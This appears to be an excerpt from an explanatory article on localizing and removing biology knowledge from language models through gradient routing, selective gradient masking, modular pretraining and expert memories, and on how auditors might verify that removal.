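| Biology | Circuit components | 26.4% | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Induction | All | 12.7% | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| Induction | Circuit components | 4.5% | 1.56 | 1.11 |

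MLP connections changed less than attention connections in every row, and the biology circuit changed less than the induction circuit. The researchers attribute this to the large number of MLP parameters, which makes knowledge stored there harder to move. They argue that this stability explains why localization seems to help unlearning, since most unlearning research concerns factual knowledge.

Training the biology circuit instead of random components lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, but guessing among WMDP's four options gives 25%, so there was little left to remove. Some of the gap between attention and MLPs may arise because the distance adds up changes over all connections, and these models have many more attention components than MLP components.

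The results still give an auditor some reason to expect an old map of biology to remain useful. But one MLP matrix holds weights for thousands of neurons, so it could keep its role in the circuit even if different neurons inside it now perform that role. Training only the circuit's components also changed the MLP part of the biology circuit more than training the whole model did (0.74 compared with 0.57), so a developer who targets unlearning in this way could make the auditor's map less reliable.

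### Choosing the location during training

A developer could avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model will store a subject. LACUNA did this by planting details about invented people in scattered weights. It used a technique from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), in which a mask blocks the training signal, or gradient, outside the parts of the network that should learn from a given text. The model still uses the whole network to predict that text.

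Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the training signal in layers 6 to 18 for every entry of the residual stream except one. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the closest, even though they had applied this block only for "California". Adding a single number to that entry made the model write about California.

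Once part of a network specializes in a subject, it also tends to learn from related text that nobody has labeled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. This could help with biology, where a developer can't expect to label every relevant sentence, such as one about dough rising in a warm kitchen.

### Reserving neurons for biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), to a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. They then treated articles in three ways:

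| Articles | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved weights only |
| Random 10% of the others | Off | All except reserved weights |
| The rest | On | All |

The rest of the network learns to work without the reserved weights by training on the articles in the middle row. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

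For comparison, other models were trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed articles labeled as biology, and a strict filter also removed those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The models were judged by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a high loss on biology articles suggests successful removal.

SGTM produced a higher biology loss than either filter. It also predicted articles in the neighboring subjects better than the strictly filtered model. This makes sense if medical articles contain biology that isn't labeled as such. A weakly filtered model learns that biology in its ordinary weights, while SGTM can absorb some of it into the reserved ones. SGTM performed slightly worse on other subjects, which the researchers compare to losing about 5% of the training compute.

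The researchers also ran a relearning test. They retrained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text, until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model trained on everything:

| Removal method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, resisted relearning for only a seventh as long as SGTM. The filtered models are a more useful comparison because they were never trained on the biology articles. SGTM's result was similar to theirs, which suggests that little biology remained outside the reserved weights. However, some of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models of equal general ability, its relearning eventually matched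 that of the weakly filtered model.

These experiments measured how well the model predicts text, not whether it can explain a mechanism or give a working procedure. It is also still hard to separate biology from related subjects. Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to build the six models in their study of entanglement, but they kept the reserved weights and applied ordinary unlearning methods. Unlearning biology damaged the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science more than their knowledge of less related subjects.

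### Measuring what leaks out

To control the labeling errors, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabeled and measured how much of it the ordinary weights learned:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens in training).

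When a fifth of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM leaked more in smaller models, but in the largest model tested, with 64 million parameters, its leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled.

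Spanish is probably easier to isolate than biology because it has many words that never appear in English stories. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on more realistic subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). They added a small MLP module to every layer for each subject. Text about virology always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared weights, so deleting the module should remove what it learned.

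With labels on only half the training data, deleting the modules left the model with the same loss on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the advantage of deleting modules over filtering, but they have not tested this directly.

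Much of the remaining 60% could come from general skill at predicting scientific prose rather than knowledge of virology. In a simpler test with labeled children's stories, a filtered model scored 65% on a topic absent from its training data. An auditor should therefore compare the model being audited with one trained on filtered data, rather than expect it to perform as if it had learned nothing.

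The tests covered models with up to 5 billion parameters, and larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. They also say that Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models. The researchers don't yet know whether training a model to follow instructions would weaken the separation.

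*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) isolates sources more finely, treating each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. When a developer removes one source, the model keeps facts that also appear in related articles. For example, removing the article on yeast would leave whatever the model had learned about yeast from articles on bread and beer.

### Damaging the content or the address

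A separate memory can also give facts a known location. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on about 40,000 synthetic facts, each linking one entity to another by a relation. One model passes its state through the same three layers four times and reads from a shared memory between passes. The memory consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts to use. In effect, the router locates the facts stored in the experts.

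| Part disabled | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Experts | 2.0% |
| Router | 1.3% |
| Whole memory output | 33% |

The router has only about 0.15% as many parameters as the memory. Disabling it makes the model recall almost nothing, even though the experts are unchanged. Disabling an entity cell may likewise block access to facts that remain in the weights.

The 33% shows that the model also learned some facts outside the memory. Oddly, disabling the experts alone did more damage than switching off the memory's whole output. Niu says only that the two interventions differ and their results aren't directly comparable.

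For each fact tested, recall depended mostly on a single expert. Suppressing that expert throughout the computation reduced recall to 17% on average, while suppressing a different one had no effect. The model also used the same expert when it needed the fact for the second step of a longer question. When Niu changed a fact in the memory, the model gave the correct new answer to 78–92% of the two-step questions that depended on it. In an ordinary transformer, edits carried over to at most 3% of such questions.

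This is close to a hub for one fact, but it doesn't bring together everything about one entity. With 128 experts for 40,000 facts, each expert handles more than 300 facts on average, so deleting one expert would remove many unrelated facts.

Deleting a random half of the experts' parameters left the model able to recall 79% of single facts, but reduced its accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 81% to 2%. If a similar pattern holds for natural language, an evaluator who asked only about warm kitchens might conclude that a model had forgotten yeast when it could still answer a direct question about it. Niu does not claim that the results extend beyond synthetic facts.

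### Auditing a location chosen in advance

If a developer has reserved weights for biology, an auditor can check that those weights are zero or missing from the released model. The check doesn't depend on a list of questions or on anyone mentioning yeast by name. But the finished weights don't show which text the developer used to train them, so the auditor would also need the labels, the training code and evidence that the developer followed the procedure.

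A built-in location would be less useful for listing what a model knows. The auditor could run a large body of text through the model with the reserved weights on and off, and note where its predictions get worse. Roland and colleagues made such a comparison and found that the loss rose mainly on a small number of specialized tokens. The comparison could show which topics depend on a module, but the auditor would still need text about a procedure to discover that the model knows it.

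Leakage means that zeroing the reserved weights removes only part of the knowledge. To detect it, an auditor would need to question and retrain the model, ideally alongside a control trained on filtered text. A leakage of 1% is an average, so the model could have lost most of biology but kept one complete procedure that appeared in unlabeled text. It could also work out a missing step from general chemistry, or use instructions in the prompt, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues expect their method would not prevent.

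Reserving neurons doesn't help with existing models, because it would control only what they learn next. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues cite a method meant to move unwanted knowledge into new neurons after training. An auditor would then have to verify that the knowledge was gone from the original weights, without knowing which ones had held it.
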